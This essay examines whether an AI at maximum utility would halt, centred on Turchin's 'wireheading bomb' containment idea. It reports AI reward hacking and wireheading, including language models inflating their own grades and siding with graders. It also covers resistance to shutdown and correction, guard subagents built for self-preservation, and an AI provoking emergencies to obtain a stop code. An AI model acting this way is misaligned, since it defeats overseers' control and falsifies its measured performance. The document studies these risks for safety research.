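# Would an AI that had reached maximum utility stop acting, and would its subagents stop with it?

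## The claim that a fully satisfied AI would stop

Many proposals for halting a dangerous artificial intelligence have its operators cut the power, block its access to networks or destroy the computer it runs on. A smaller group relies on satisfying the AI instead. An AI that pursues a goal acts because some outcomes score higher than others on its internal scale, and the hope is that an AI at the top of its scale will have no reason to do anything more.

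Alexey Turchin, who writes about global catastrophic risks, posted the idea that a fully satisfied AI would stop on LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, in June 2017. His note, *Wireheading bomb*, describes two versions. In the first, designers leave the part of the program that scores the AI's results in plain view in its source code. An AI that tries to improve itself will reach that code, give itself the maximum score and stop. In the second, designers lock the scoring in a cryptographic box that the AI cannot open, and keep secret a string of numbers that makes the box give the maximum score. Turchin thought an AI that received this stop code would halt, and would even help its operators to halt it.

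A commenter liked the first version but asked what guaranteed that the AI would stop. An AI with access to its own source code can presumably change the limit as well as the score, so it is unclear what makes any particular score the maximum. If every action has the same expected utility (roughly, the same average score), a program that searches for the best action may return any of them, and "no action" is only the most obvious candidate. An AI that had achieved all its goals might also lose its overall direction but have no incentive to switch off the sub-programs it had left running. The commenter also worried that, before the stop, an AI that learned of or guessed at the mechanism might make triggering it its only goal.

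In his answer, Turchin described the bomb as a last resort and said it would now work only if the scoring happened in a separate box, which in effect abandons the first version. He agreed that programs left running could be a problem and added, "We still don't have a theory of AI halting." He considered the worry about the time before the stop even more serious, because the mechanism could turn a safe AI into a dangerous "addict".

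Turchin nevertheless kept the idea. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021), a catalogue of more than fifty ways to confine an AI, repeats the proposal almost word for word among the measures for an AI that has already escaped. *Wireheading as containment*, a later, undated forum post signed ckl, revives the idea and acknowledges Turchin's version as a forerunner.

### Why a stop that the AI wants is attractive

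The claim is appealing because ordinary off switches may fail. The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that a goal-driven system will resist its operators' attempts to turn it off unless they take special precautions, even if nobody programs it with a survival instinct. For example, an AI that runs a paperclip workshop makes no more paperclips once someone switches it off, so a plan that disables the switch scores better than one that leaves it within reach.

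Omohundro argues that other restrictions have similar problems. External limits on a system's ability to improve itself lead to an arms race of measures and countermeasures. Designers could try an internal restraint, such as a revulsion against changing its own machine code, but the system would still have a motive to get the benefits of the change without triggering the revulsion, for instance by building other systems. A stop code seems to end this contest, because the AI has no reason to defeat a mechanism that gives it the most utility it can get.

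*Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, an essay that quotes Omohundro to dispute him, rejects the premise that every AI will develop this resistance however well its makers design it. If the essay is right about a given AI, its operators have a working off switch and little use for a bomb. The proposal is useful only for systems of the kind Omohundro feared, which are also the systems most likely to find a gap in it.

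### The terms, in a paperclip workshop

Suppose the workshop has one order, for 1,000 paperclips, and an AI buys the wire, runs the presses and packs the boxes.

A **utility function** assigns a number to each possible outcome, and an agent uses these numbers to rank its plans. The workshop AI's function could be the number of clips delivered divided by 1,000, with no credit for clips beyond the order. Half the order then has a utility of 0.5, and the full order has a utility of 1. Saying that the AI "wants" to fill the order is shorthand for this ranking and implies nothing about feelings.

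The AI can rarely be sure of a plan's outcome, so it compares plans by **expected utility**, the average utility of a plan's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one supplier's wire will certainly yield 900 clips, while a second supplier's wire has an even chance of yielding 1,000 or 600. The first plan has an expected utility of 0.9, and the second has half of 1 plus half of 0.6, or 0.8. The AI buys from the first supplier, although only the second offers a chance of a complete order.

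A **reward signal** is a number the agent receives while it runs. The process that produces this number is part of the world and can be tampered with. In the workshop, the signal could be the reading of an electric eye above the conveyor belt, which adds one each time something passes beneath it. Waving a strip of cardboard under the eye raises the reading just as a clip does.

The **ceiling** is the highest value that a bounded utility function or reward signal can take. The utility function above has a ceiling of 1. If the counter over the belt has a four-digit display, the ceiling of the reward signal is 9,999. Many goals have no ceiling. For example, an AI that gets one point of utility per clip, without limit, can always gain utility by making another. Turchin blurs this distinction by promising the AI its "maximum utility" in one sentence and "infinite reward" in the next. The argument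 for a stop works only if there is a highest value that the AI can reach.

**Wireheading** means getting a high reward or utility reading by altering what produces the reading, without achieving what the designers wanted it to measure. The workshop AI would be wireheading if it rewired the counter to show 9,999 while the belt was empty. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, describes wireheading as something reaching into the agent's head and turning up a counter. The word comes from experiments in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains through electrodes. Some pressed it until they died of hunger or thirst. The rats are a poor precedent for an AI quietly stopping, since they neglected everything else but kept pressing the button.

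A **subagent** is a program or agent, however simple, that another agent has started and that can act without further instructions from it. If the workshop AI sets up a program that checks the stock every night and orders wire when it runs low, that program is a subagent. So is a robot cart that keeps carrying boxes to the loading door.

Turchin and his commenter used "reward" and "utility" interchangeably, but much of the later disagreement depends on the difference. A **utility maximiser** judges every plan, including plans to change itself, by its current utility function. A **reward maximiser** picks the plans it predicts will bring the most reward signal, however that signal comes about. Suppose each ran the workshop and could use a screwdriver to tamper with an unguarded counter. The reward maximiser would rate this plan highly because a higher count would bring more reward signal.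 The utility maximiser would give it no value because its utility function is about clips delivered, and tampering with the counter delivers none.

### Four premises

With these terms the claim that a fully satisfied AI would stop, and that its subagents would stop with it, comes apart into four premises:

1. An AI that can edit its own utility will set it to the maximum.
2. At the maximum, the AI has nothing left to gain.
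3. An AI with nothing left to gain does nothing.
4. When the AI does nothing, everything it started stops too.

Any of the four premises can fail while the other three hold, which makes the claim weaker than it sounds. If each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41 percent. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

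*Wireheading as containment* defends the first premise. It holds that any sufficiently capable optimiser that reflects on itself will notice that an internal simulation delivers utility faster and more reliably than the outside world, and will choose the simulation without anyone having to lure it there. Eurisko, an early self-improving program, is a modest precedent. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* mentions that one of Eurisko's rules hacked the program's internal measure of utility. But being able to edit a goal does not give an agent a motive to edit it. The workshop's utility maximiser could rewrite its function to assign maximum utility to an empty belt, but under its current function that would count as failing to fill the order. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt,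 Filan and colleagues, 2016) formally studies whether agents with access to their own code would want to switch to easier goals.

The stop code avoids this difficulty because people supply the maximum, rather than the AI choosing it. The code requires only that the AI value what the box delivers, instead of the first premise, but it still requires the other three premises.

The second premise fails if the maximum can rise or if the AI can fall below it. Turchin and Denkenberger write that an AI that hacks its own reward may stop all activity in the outside world, or may build ever larger blocks of memory to hold a larger number. In the workshop, that would mean adding a fifth digit to the display, then a sixth, and eventually using more floor space to fit them. Even with a fixed display, a reading of 9,999 lasts only while the counter has power and nobody resets it, so an AI that cares about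 tomorrow's reading has a reason to guard the counter today. AISafety.info likewise says that wireheading could be benign if the AI simply stopped, but a problem if a powerful AI acted to keep people from interrupting it.

In the revival of the idea, the author wants the AI to lose any sense of sequence in time, so that it can no longer represent a future self worth protecting, but concedes that no current hardware makes this possible. Without that change, the AI would be stuck in a loop of high reward, with "every reason to self-preserve". This concession comes close to withdrawing the proposal for any machine that can be built today.

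Even if the ceiling is fixed and nothing threatens the AI's place there, the third premise has a gap. An agent is **indifferent** when every available action has the same expected utility, and an indifferent agent has no reason to prefer rest. Once the workshop AI's utility is at 1 and will stay there whatever happens, spending the afternoon idle, running the presses until the wire is gone, and selling the building all score 1. The utility function in this example has no term for effort, whereas people find effort tiring, which is perhaps why they tend to picture a contented AI at rest. Whether the AI is idle therefore depends on some other part of its design, which the proposal does not specify.

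The fourth premise is that the AI's subagents would stop with it. The program that orders wire each night does not consult the AI before it acts, so it would keep running after the AI stopped. Turchin and Denkenberger describe two outcomes for the much larger case of a single AI that runs most of the world's systems. If it halts, everything under its control may stop working, including critical infrastructure and even brain implants. Or its robotic agents may carry on without central supervision and develop dangerous behaviour of their own, such as military drones that start wars. So even if the fourth premise holds and everything stops, the result can still be very harmful.

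The 2017 commenter was describing leftover subagents, which keep running because nobody has a reason to end them. In his 2021 catalogue, Turchin reports a stronger objection, which he credits to a private exchange with S. Armstrong: the AI could create subagents on purpose, to protect it while it enjoys its reward. The existence of these guards would show that the AI had still seen something to gain. A designer might deal with leftover subagents by making every program expire unless the AI renews it, but guards that the AI builds to outlast any interruption would be harder to deal with.

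In 2017 Turchin advised using the maximal reward before the AI had created many subagents. He later listed the bomb among the remedies for an AI already loose in the world, which is hard to reconcile with that advice because such an AI has had more time and room than any other to create subagents.

### Before the maximum

Even if all four premises hold, a fifth question is how the AI would behave before it reached its maximum. Once a reward maximiser learns of a stop code, its best plan is to obtain the code. In the paperclip example, it would try to get into the owner's safe instead of filling the order. The commenter pointed out in 2017 that such an AI might do enough damage to force people to open the box and shut it down, and Turchin conceded in 2021 that it might become obsessed with the code. The proposal's main advantage over an ordinary off switch was that the AI would want to be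 stopped, but this also gives the AI a reason to cause the emergency for which its operators were saving the code.

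## Would an AI set its own utility to the maximum?

The claim that an AI will set its own utility to the maximum is best known from a joke by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, who tweeted that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". He called this the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. He was targeting the kind of scenario that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous, in which an AI turns the Earth and much of space into paperclip factories. The blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* interprets Bach as saying that such an AI would see how hard this was and drug itself into no longer caring about paperclips. The post also traces the idea to Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, in which a smart machine first considers whether it is easier to do a task or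 to get out of it.

The serious argument behind the joke is that whenever an AI could cause a catastrophe in pursuit of a high score, there seems to be a quicker way to get the same score. An AI that counts smiles could fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces, but it could also show its cameras a picture of a smile, raise the counter directly, or rewrite its scoring to always return the largest number the machine can store. Any of these is faster and less risky than rebuilding a solar system, so by this argument a capable AI would choose one of them and leave everyone else alone.

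### Which function does the judging

Suppose the workshop AI's utility is the number of paperclips it makes, and it has two plans. Plan A makes 100 paperclips. Plan B makes no paperclips and rewrites the utility function so that it always returns 1,000,000. The AI's present function gives plan A a score of 100 and plan B a score of 0. But if the AI scores each plan by the function it would have afterwards, plan A still gets 100, because it leaves the function unchanged, while plan B gets 1,000,000.

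A utility maximiser judges plans by its present utility function, so it chooses plan A. The difficulty of the plans matters much less than Bach's joke suggests. Even if plan A had a one percent chance of success and plan B took a single keystroke, plan A would score 1 and plan B would score 0.

Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), quotes a version of this reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people killed and can predict what he would do after taking it. Yampolskiy also quotes Omohundro, who applies the same reasoning to a chess machine that could raise its own count of wins.

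A defender of the Lebowski argument can question whether a machine scored by a counter would care about anything but the counter. The machine may know that raising the count is cheating, but knowing this does not by itself give it a reason to stop. The defender can also point to a tension in the usual worries about AI. If engineers can define winning at chess well enough that the machine rejects every fake win, they should also be able to define what it means to harm nobody. If they can define neither, cheating looks at least as likely as catastrophe.

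The second objection is weaker than it looks, because an AI can reject plan B without having the goal its designers intended. It only needs a goal that concerns something outside its own counter. An AI that came out of training wanting heaps of tiny chess pieces would have the same reason as Gandhi to protect that goal. The first objection is harder to dismiss, because a machine that cares only about its counter is possible, though it is a different kind of agent from the one in the reply.

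### Three kinds of agent

Everitt and colleagues made this difference precise. In their model, the agent takes an action at each time step and receives a percept, which is whatever its sensors report. A utility function gives each step a number between 0 and 1. The agent adds up these numbers, multiplying each successive one by a further factor of γ (gamma), which is between 0 and 1, so that later utility counts for less. If γ is 0.9, an agent that gets 1 at every step forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In general, the highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ).

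Each action also determines what the agent will be like at the next step. In one version of the model, the agent chooses its next policy, the rule by which it picks actions. In the other, it chooses its next utility function, and its policy changes because the later agent acts on the new function. Everitt and colleagues let the agent make any such change at any time, which gives it more power than a real machine would have. They do not penalise the changes themselves, because utility in the model depends only on what happens in the world.

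The agent values an action as follows:

value of an action = expected value of (utility of this step + γ × value of everything after it)

This leaves open which utility function measures each step and which policy the agent expects to follow later. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that differ on these points.

| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Policy the agent expects to follow | Attitude to changing itself | Main danger |
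|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Either its present or its future policy | Favours it | Cares only about surviving |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present policy | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present one | The policy it will have by then | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

Everitt and colleagues prove that for the hedonistic agent, the agent premise 1 describes, no plan beats installing a utility function that always returns 1. Every step then scores 1, which gives the maximum total, 1/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9 and honest work earns the workshop AI 0.5 per step, working is worth 5 and the rewrite is worth 10. But if honest work already earned 1 per step, both plans would be worth 10, and the agent would gain nothing by rewriting itself.

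The ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function but does not foresee that changing itself will change its later choices. It therefore assigns the same value to two plans that differ only in such a change, and may follow either. It has no reason to seek an easier goal, but it can end up with one by accident. For example, the paper counts it as self-modification when a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its computer.

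The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts what its changed self would do. Suppose a new policy would make a worse choice, by that function, after some possible percept. The model gives every percept a probability above zero, so this one bad choice lowers the expected utility of adopting the policy, and the agent keeps its old one. Everitt and colleagues repeat this argument from step to step to prove that every policy the agent adopts will choose as well as the original, judged by the original function. The agent can still rewrite its code to run faster, because that does not harm its goal.

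A program that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface illustrates the difference between hedonistic and realistic agents. The program discovers a bug that lets it permanently set its own utility to 1 by typing a command. A hedonistic program types the command and then only needs to make sure that nobody reverses it. A realistic program predicts that it would play worse chess afterwards, so it does not type the command.

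*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) had already proved a similar result under three assumptions: the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, its environment cannot read or write its program, and it changes itself only for a strict improvement. Hibbard defends the last assumption by asking why an agent would make the effort to change itself for no gain. But an agent whose utility function ignores effort might still change itself when doing so is tied with staying the same. Everitt and colleagues remove this assumption and show that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes, however it breaks ties.

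These results count against the first version of Turchin's bomb, which leaves the scoring code where the AI can easily find it. A realistic agent would find the code but have no reason to use it. It would also resist designers who tried to replace a badly chosen utility function with a better one. However, the proof assumes a perfectly rational agent that knows which of its actions will modify it and how. Everitt and colleagues say future work should relax this assumption.

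### Agents that maximise an input

The chess program's utility is the reward the chess software sends it. A realistic version would not change its utility function, but it might hack the software to report wins that never happened. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule this out, because it protects only the utility function, not the information that goes into it.

This is why the distinction between utility maximisers and reward maximisers matters for premise 1. A reward maximiser can be thought of as an agent whose utility function is simply the value of its reward signal. Such an agent would tamper with the workshop's counter, but it has no reason to edit its utility function, which already matches its goal. So the premise can be false as stated even though the AI wireheads, because the AI leaves its utility function alone.

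In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau use an imaginary device called a delusion box to study this kind of tampering. The box sits between the world and the agent's sensors, and the agent can program it to alter anything that passes through. One of their agents is a reinforcement learner, whose utility is the reward it observes. Once it is confident enough that the box exists, it programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step.

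Ring and Orseau work out how confident the agent must be that the box exists before it will use it. If P is the agent's probability that the box exists and r is the average reward from honest work, using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), on the generous assumption that the agent would receive the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r). This threshold is about 67 percent if r is 0.5 and about 91 percent if r is 0.9. A higher r raises the threshold, but for any r below 1 there is a level of confidence at which the agent will use the box.

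The same paper considers three other agents. An agent whose goal is to observe a certain pattern also uses the box if faking the pattern is quicker than producing it. An agent that tries to predict its observations programs the box to show something easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because the box hides the world it wants to learn about. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not prove all of them. The results concern idealised agents without the limits of a real computer.

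Hibbard addresses the delusion box by calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. He compares this to his concern for his dogs. He cannot see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness by that belief. A false picture of contented dogs would not serve his goal, because it would leave him worse informed about the real ones.

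In one of his two examples, the agent has to predict a variable that it can observe. The variable holds its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. An agent that watches it can predict three steps out of four with certainty and guesses the fourth, so it is right 87.5 percent of the time. If the agent overwrites its own observations, it loses track of the variable and is right only half the time. In the other example, the agent's utility depends on a variable it cannot see and must infer from two that it can. The usual sequence has a 1 percent chance of breaking at each step, so the agent has to keep watching. In both examples, the agent does not overwrite its observations.

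Hibbard cautions that two examples do not prove that a broad class of agents will avoid deluding themselves. Hibbard also notes that designers must describe the goal in advance, for instance as the health of a man named John Smith, and the agent may find nothing in its model that fits the description. And if the world is fully predictable, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe it, so it loses this reason not to distort its observations. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* adds that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

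### When changing the utility function pays

The proofs of goal preservation assume that the rest of the world does not react to an agent's changes to itself. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, consider what happens when other agents do react. They give three conditions that probably cover most cases in which an AI would want to change its utility function:

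1. The AI expects the change to leave it better off, as measured by its old function.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

Their main example is a promise to a woman named Alice. In the workshop, suppose Alice can supply enough wire for 50 paperclips, and the AI promises her 10 of the clips. Once the wire arrived, giving Alice her 10 clips would only leave the AI with fewer, so it would break its promise. Alice can see this and sends no wire. But if the AI visibly changes its utility function so that breaking a promise would greatly lower its utility, Alice sends the wire and the AI keeps 40 clips. The change is better by its old utility function, because the AI ends up with 40 clips instead of none.

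The same reasoning applies to threats and to resisting blackmail. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to change its goals, because it need not worry about how others treat it. But Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs competing closely for survival might give up almost all their original goals for ones that help them deal with rivals.

These exceptions give little support to premise 1. An AI that made a promise and then installed a constant utility function would have no reason to keep the promise, so nobody would want to deal with it except a partner who wanted it to have a constant function. For example, the workshop's owner could offer to make 200 paperclips by hand if the AI adopted plan B. Plan B would then be worth 200 paperclips by the AI's present function, compared with 100 for plan A. But the AI would have to trust the owner to make the paperclips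 after it had stopped caring whether he did.

Miller and colleagues do not count wireheading as a real exception to the principle that an agent judges changes by its present goals. If an AI tampers with its internal gauge of progress, they say, its goal was a high reading all along, and designers who believed the goal was progress itself were wrong. On this account the principle still holds, but it can no longer predict whether a particular AI will tamper with its gauge, because that depends on which goal the AI really has.

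In his earlier survey, Yampolskiy acknowledged a consensus that advanced AIs would choose not to wirehead, but he considered the problem unsolved. His main objection was that no agent can perfectly predict the effects of changing itself. A superintelligent machine might make trillions of decisions per second, so he concluded that even one that judged such changes with 99 percent accuracy would go wrong as soon as it was turned on.

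The calculation is too pessimistic, because few of an AI's decisions would be about rewriting its goals, and an AI that knew it was fallible could avoid such changes unless the gain was large. Even so, at 99 percent accuracy, the chance of making no mistake falls to about half after 69 decisions. But a mistake in rewriting its goals could give the AI almost any goal, and very few possible goals are satisfied by every outcome. Yampolskiy's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI's goals will stay fixed, but a poor reason to expect its utility to end up at the maximum.

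He also suggests that an AI that fully understood its design might decide that its real aim was to fulfil goals in general, and then switch to easier ones. This would be true of a hedonistic agent, but a realistic agent has no such general aim, and understanding its design would not give it one.

### Which kind of agent training produces

Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s, came close to doing what Turchin's bomb requires. Yampolskiy recounts that Lenat used to leave it running overnight and often found it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its own rules so that making no errors counted as much as making new discoveries, and had then met the new standard by doing nothing for the rest of the night. Lenat fixed this by moving the scoring code to where Eurisko couldn't modify it.

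The program Eurisko gave itself the easier goal of avoiding errors and then stopped, because a program that does nothing makes no errors. A utility function that returned the maximum for everything would not have favoured inaction.

Modern language models get much of their behaviour from reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, a grader scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Everitt and colleagues associated reinforcement learning with their hedonistic agent, and warned that this kind of design gives an agent an incentive to modify itself.

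The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training with rewards does not make a system want rewards. The training algorithm uses the reward to strengthen whatever processes in the model led to the answer, and those processes may have nothing to do with reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. If the task is to eat pizza, for example, a reward optimizer would rather get the reward without eating the pizza than eat the pizza without getting the reward.

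Part of the dispute that followed is about what "optimisation target" means. The training algorithm clearly selects for reward, but the trained model may pursue something else. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited his claim to methods that adjust a model's behaviour directly from rewards, without using a model of the environment to plan. An agent that plans by searching for the action with the highest predicted reward does have reward as its target, because its designers built it that way. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the question. It reports that gwern, a pseudonymous writer, argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

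Language models also complicate Turner's case because they learn from huge amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins. An animal or a simple robot may develop other goals long before it has any concept of a reward signal. A language model has already read about rewards and graders, so training can strengthen any tendency it has to think about them. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that leads directly to rewarded behaviour. But it adds that the same reasoning makes several related motives plausible, so a model that performs well in training need not be seeking reward itself.

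Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what happens when a model can set its own reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each training run had 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. There were three conditions:

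- In the control condition, the model answered and received a reward based on an external measure of accuracy.
- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward.
- In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade was its reward.

The last two conditions used the same instructions, so any difference between them should come from the model's control over its reward. Africa and Ting also proved that if manipulation always gives the full reward of 1, and honest work always gives less, an agent gets the most reward by manipulating at every step. If honest work gives at most 0.2, for example, the agent gets at least 0.8 less reward from each step of work than from manipulating.

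The models mostly behaved as this predicts. When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. The gap between average grade and average accuracy was about 0.92 for summaries but about 0.20 for film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still reached an accuracy of 0.75, so a model can learn a task while cheating on it.

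Only part of this inflation came from the reward. In the "honest" condition, where grades made no difference, the gap for summaries was already about 0.55. Subtracting that leaves about 0.37 from control over the reward. Africa and Ting caution that they tested only two small models and a very simple way to cheat.

The experiment shows that training can produce a model that wireheads, but it does not show that the model wants reward. On Turner's account, which explains the result just as well, training strengthened the habit of giving high grades because high grades earned reward. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to change what the model believes will be rewarded and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

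*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026) reports an experiment of this kind. The researchers trained models on made-up documents about a grader that rewards behavior conflicting with what users or developers want, then measured how often the models followed each side. They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On coding and alignment tasks, these versions often sided with the grader, and later versions did so more often.

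The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, after training a copy of it to exploit flaws in its grading. Beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour towards the grader's preferences by 33 percent on average, and the copy's by 86 percent. This is stronger evidence against Turner's view than the self-grading experiment, because the models responded to new information about what earned reward instead of repeating an old habit. But the o3 versions lacked the safety training that normally comes before release, and following a grader's preferences falls far short of rewriting one's own reward.

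A post on OpenAI's alignment blog about the same research says that training versions of several leading models reason explicitly about what a grader wants, even without special prompting. The post describes such reasoning as a poor measure of reward-seeking, because a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without mentioning them. It also notes that a model may value the grader's approval for its own sake or seek it to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding modification. The experiment does not distinguish between these motives, but premise 1 depends on which one a model has. A model that valued approval for its own sake might well set its reward to the maximum if it could, but a model protecting another goal would have no reason to replace that goal with one that anything would satisfy.

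## Would anything be left to gain at the maximum?

An AI that reaches maximum utility, either by tampering with its reward or because its operators give it the stop code, may still have something to gain, contrary to Premise 2. An agent chooses plans by their expected utility, and a plan's expected utility equals the maximum only if every outcome the agent considers possible has maximum utility. A utility function can therefore have a maximum that no plan's expected utility reaches.

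An AI near its maximum might keep acting because it is not certain that it has succeeded, wants its reward to last, or can raise the maximum. A design that removes one of these motives may leave the others in place.

### Doubt about having succeeded

Suppose the workshop AI gets a utility of 1 if it delivers the full order of 1,000 paperclips and 0 if it delivers any fewer. It has packed the boxes and is 99.9 percent sure that they hold 1,000 clips, so stopping now has an expected utility of 0.999. It could instead open the boxes, count again and replace any missing clips. If this would correct nine out of ten shortfalls, the expected utility would rise to 0.9999. The AI therefore counts again, even though the gain is only 0.0009.

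Counting the clips raises expected utility only because the AI can replace any that are missing. If it could count but not replace them, it would become either more or less sure of success, but its expected utility, averaged over both possibilities, would still be 0.999. An AI therefore has a motive to check its work only while it can still act on what it finds.

At the same rate, the next count is worth 0.00009 and the one after that 0.000009. All future counts together are worth at most 0.001, but an AI whose utility depends on nothing else would pursue each of these gains. Bostrom made this point about an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips. It may always assign some small probability to having hallucinated the clips or falsely remembered them, so it may always expect more utility from further action than from halting.

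A forum comment from 2011 takes the idea further, arguing that once an AI has secured its goal in every ordinary scenario, all the remaining gains lie in sceptical ones, in which a demon is feeding it false experiences or a time traveller is about to undo its success. The AI gets the same utility in each ordinary scenario whatever it does, so its choice of what to do next depends only on the sceptical ones, however unlikely it thinks they are.

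*AGI and Wireheading*, a discussion on the forum of the AI company Numenta, gives a more everyday example. Alice is winning a game of chess, but Bob refuses to resign. It is her turn and her best move is to take another pawn, so she takes it, even though this raises her chance of winning only from 99.999 to 99.9991 percent.

A LessWrong user later asked whether a low ceiling on utility would help. The user imagined an AI that gets one point of utility for each paperclip in a cup, up to 25. The AI might do some strange and damaging things to fill the cup quickly, but it would then switch itself off, and it seemed much less likely to end the world than an AI with no ceiling. A respondent answered that a ceiling does not help if the AI deals in probabilities, because a 99 percent chance of a full cup is better than a 95 percent chance, and 99.9 percent is better still.

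The questioner and the critic had different machines in mind. The questioner compared the AI to a function in a computer program, which ends once it has done its job. A programmer can write a program that adds clips until a counter shows 25 and then exits. This program stops because of its exit instruction, and would do so even without a utility function. The critic was describing an AI that judges every step by expected utility, including the decision to exit. If such an AI can edit its own code, it can also remove the exit instruction.

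A ceiling does have one benefit, which is that it discourages the AI from risking its goal for a small gain. An AI that is 99.9 percent sure of success can gain at most 0.001 from anything else it does, so it should reject any further plan that has much more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining the order. An AI that gets a point for every clip without limit might accept a far larger risk for a chance of making a trillion clips. But the ceiling discourages only risks to what the AI values, so the AI could still choose a plan that does terrible harm to the neighbours without endangering the paperclips.

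Rounding might also end the checking. The most common computer format for decimals keeps about 16 significant digits, so it rounds a probability of 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ to exactly 1. An AI that stored its chance of success this way would eventually see no difference between checking and stopping. But if it stored its chance of failure instead, it could tell 10⁻¹⁷ from 10⁻¹⁸ and would keep checking.

### Deadlines and costs

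One way to end the checking is to set a deadline. If the workshop's order counts only when it is complete by five o'clock, the AI cannot correct a shortfall at six, so it gains nothing by counting then. An order to deliver 1,000 clips "as soon as possible" does not work as well, because an AI that finds a clip missing at six still gains by completing the order sooner rather than later. A goal limited in quantity therefore needs a time limit too.

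Even with a deadline, the AI may doubt that its clock is right. Suppose it thinks there is a one in a million chance that it is not yet five o'clock, and a one in a thousand chance that a clip is missing. The most it can gain by counting again is then one billionth of the utility at stake. This is not zero, but almost any other consideration would outweigh it.

A goal that repeats might also limit the checking. Suppose an AI has to make exactly ten million paperclips every year. Taking over the Earth's resources to check this year's clips would slightly reduce the chance of a miscount, but it could also stop next year's production by provoking human resistance or causing a geological disaster. After thousands of recounts, such a setback is more likely than a remaining mistake, so the AI does better to leave the Earth alone.

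This argument is weaker for an AI powerful enough to have little to fear from human resistance. A yearly goal also gives the AI a reason to protect future production, so it never finishes and keeps acting, though it may check less.

People rarely check anything so thoroughly, because they have other things to do. But an AI with several goals still might not stop checking. An AI that wanted only a designer suit, a handbag and a watch could get all three and then keep looking for signs that they were fakes.

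Designers could instead reduce the AI's utility for the effort or resources it uses. If each count lowers the workshop AI's utility by 0.0001, the first recount is still worthwhile, because it gains 0.0009. The second would gain only 0.00009, so the AI stops. Even a penalty of one billionth per count would end the checking after six recounts, because each recount gains only a tenth as much as the one before.

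*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) treats this as a general feature of agents with limited resources. It describes a decision-maker that draws options at random and keeps the best one. Each draw raises the expected value of the best option, but by less than the one before, so a decision-maker that counts effort against its utility eventually stops. If the options are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the tenth draw raises the expected best value by about 0.009, while the hundredth raises it by about 0.0001.

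A cost does not always end the checking, however:

- **The cost may fall as fast as the gain.** If the AI finds a way to make each count ten times cheaper than the last, every count remains worthwhile.
- **The AI may be able to pay once for unlimited checking.** If it can spend 0.00005 on a machine that will then check and repair the order for free, it will build the machine, which removes nearly all of the 0.001 of doubt.
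- **The cost may leave something out.** A charge for the workshop's electricity does not discourage the AI from using a neighbour's.

In *AGI and Wireheading*, the participant who gave the chess example argued that an AI would be lazy only if programmed to be, and that a programmer who wanted it to earn money probably wouldn't do that. Another participant replied that any agent has to consider time, energy and power. But a scarce resource matters to an agent only if the agent has another use for it. An AI that has achieved everything else has no better use for its electricity than checking again, so being satisfied removes one of the ordinary reasons to save it.

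*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested a penalty of this kind together with a reward that has a provable maximum. A simulated agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. It could earn a reward of up to 1 for finishing, and it also had three "needs" that grew over time. It gained reward when a need fell and lost reward when one rose, so it could never gain more than 0.75 in total from its needs per attempt. One action reset all the needs to zero but didn't help with the task. The best plan was to use this action once or twice and still reach the goal.

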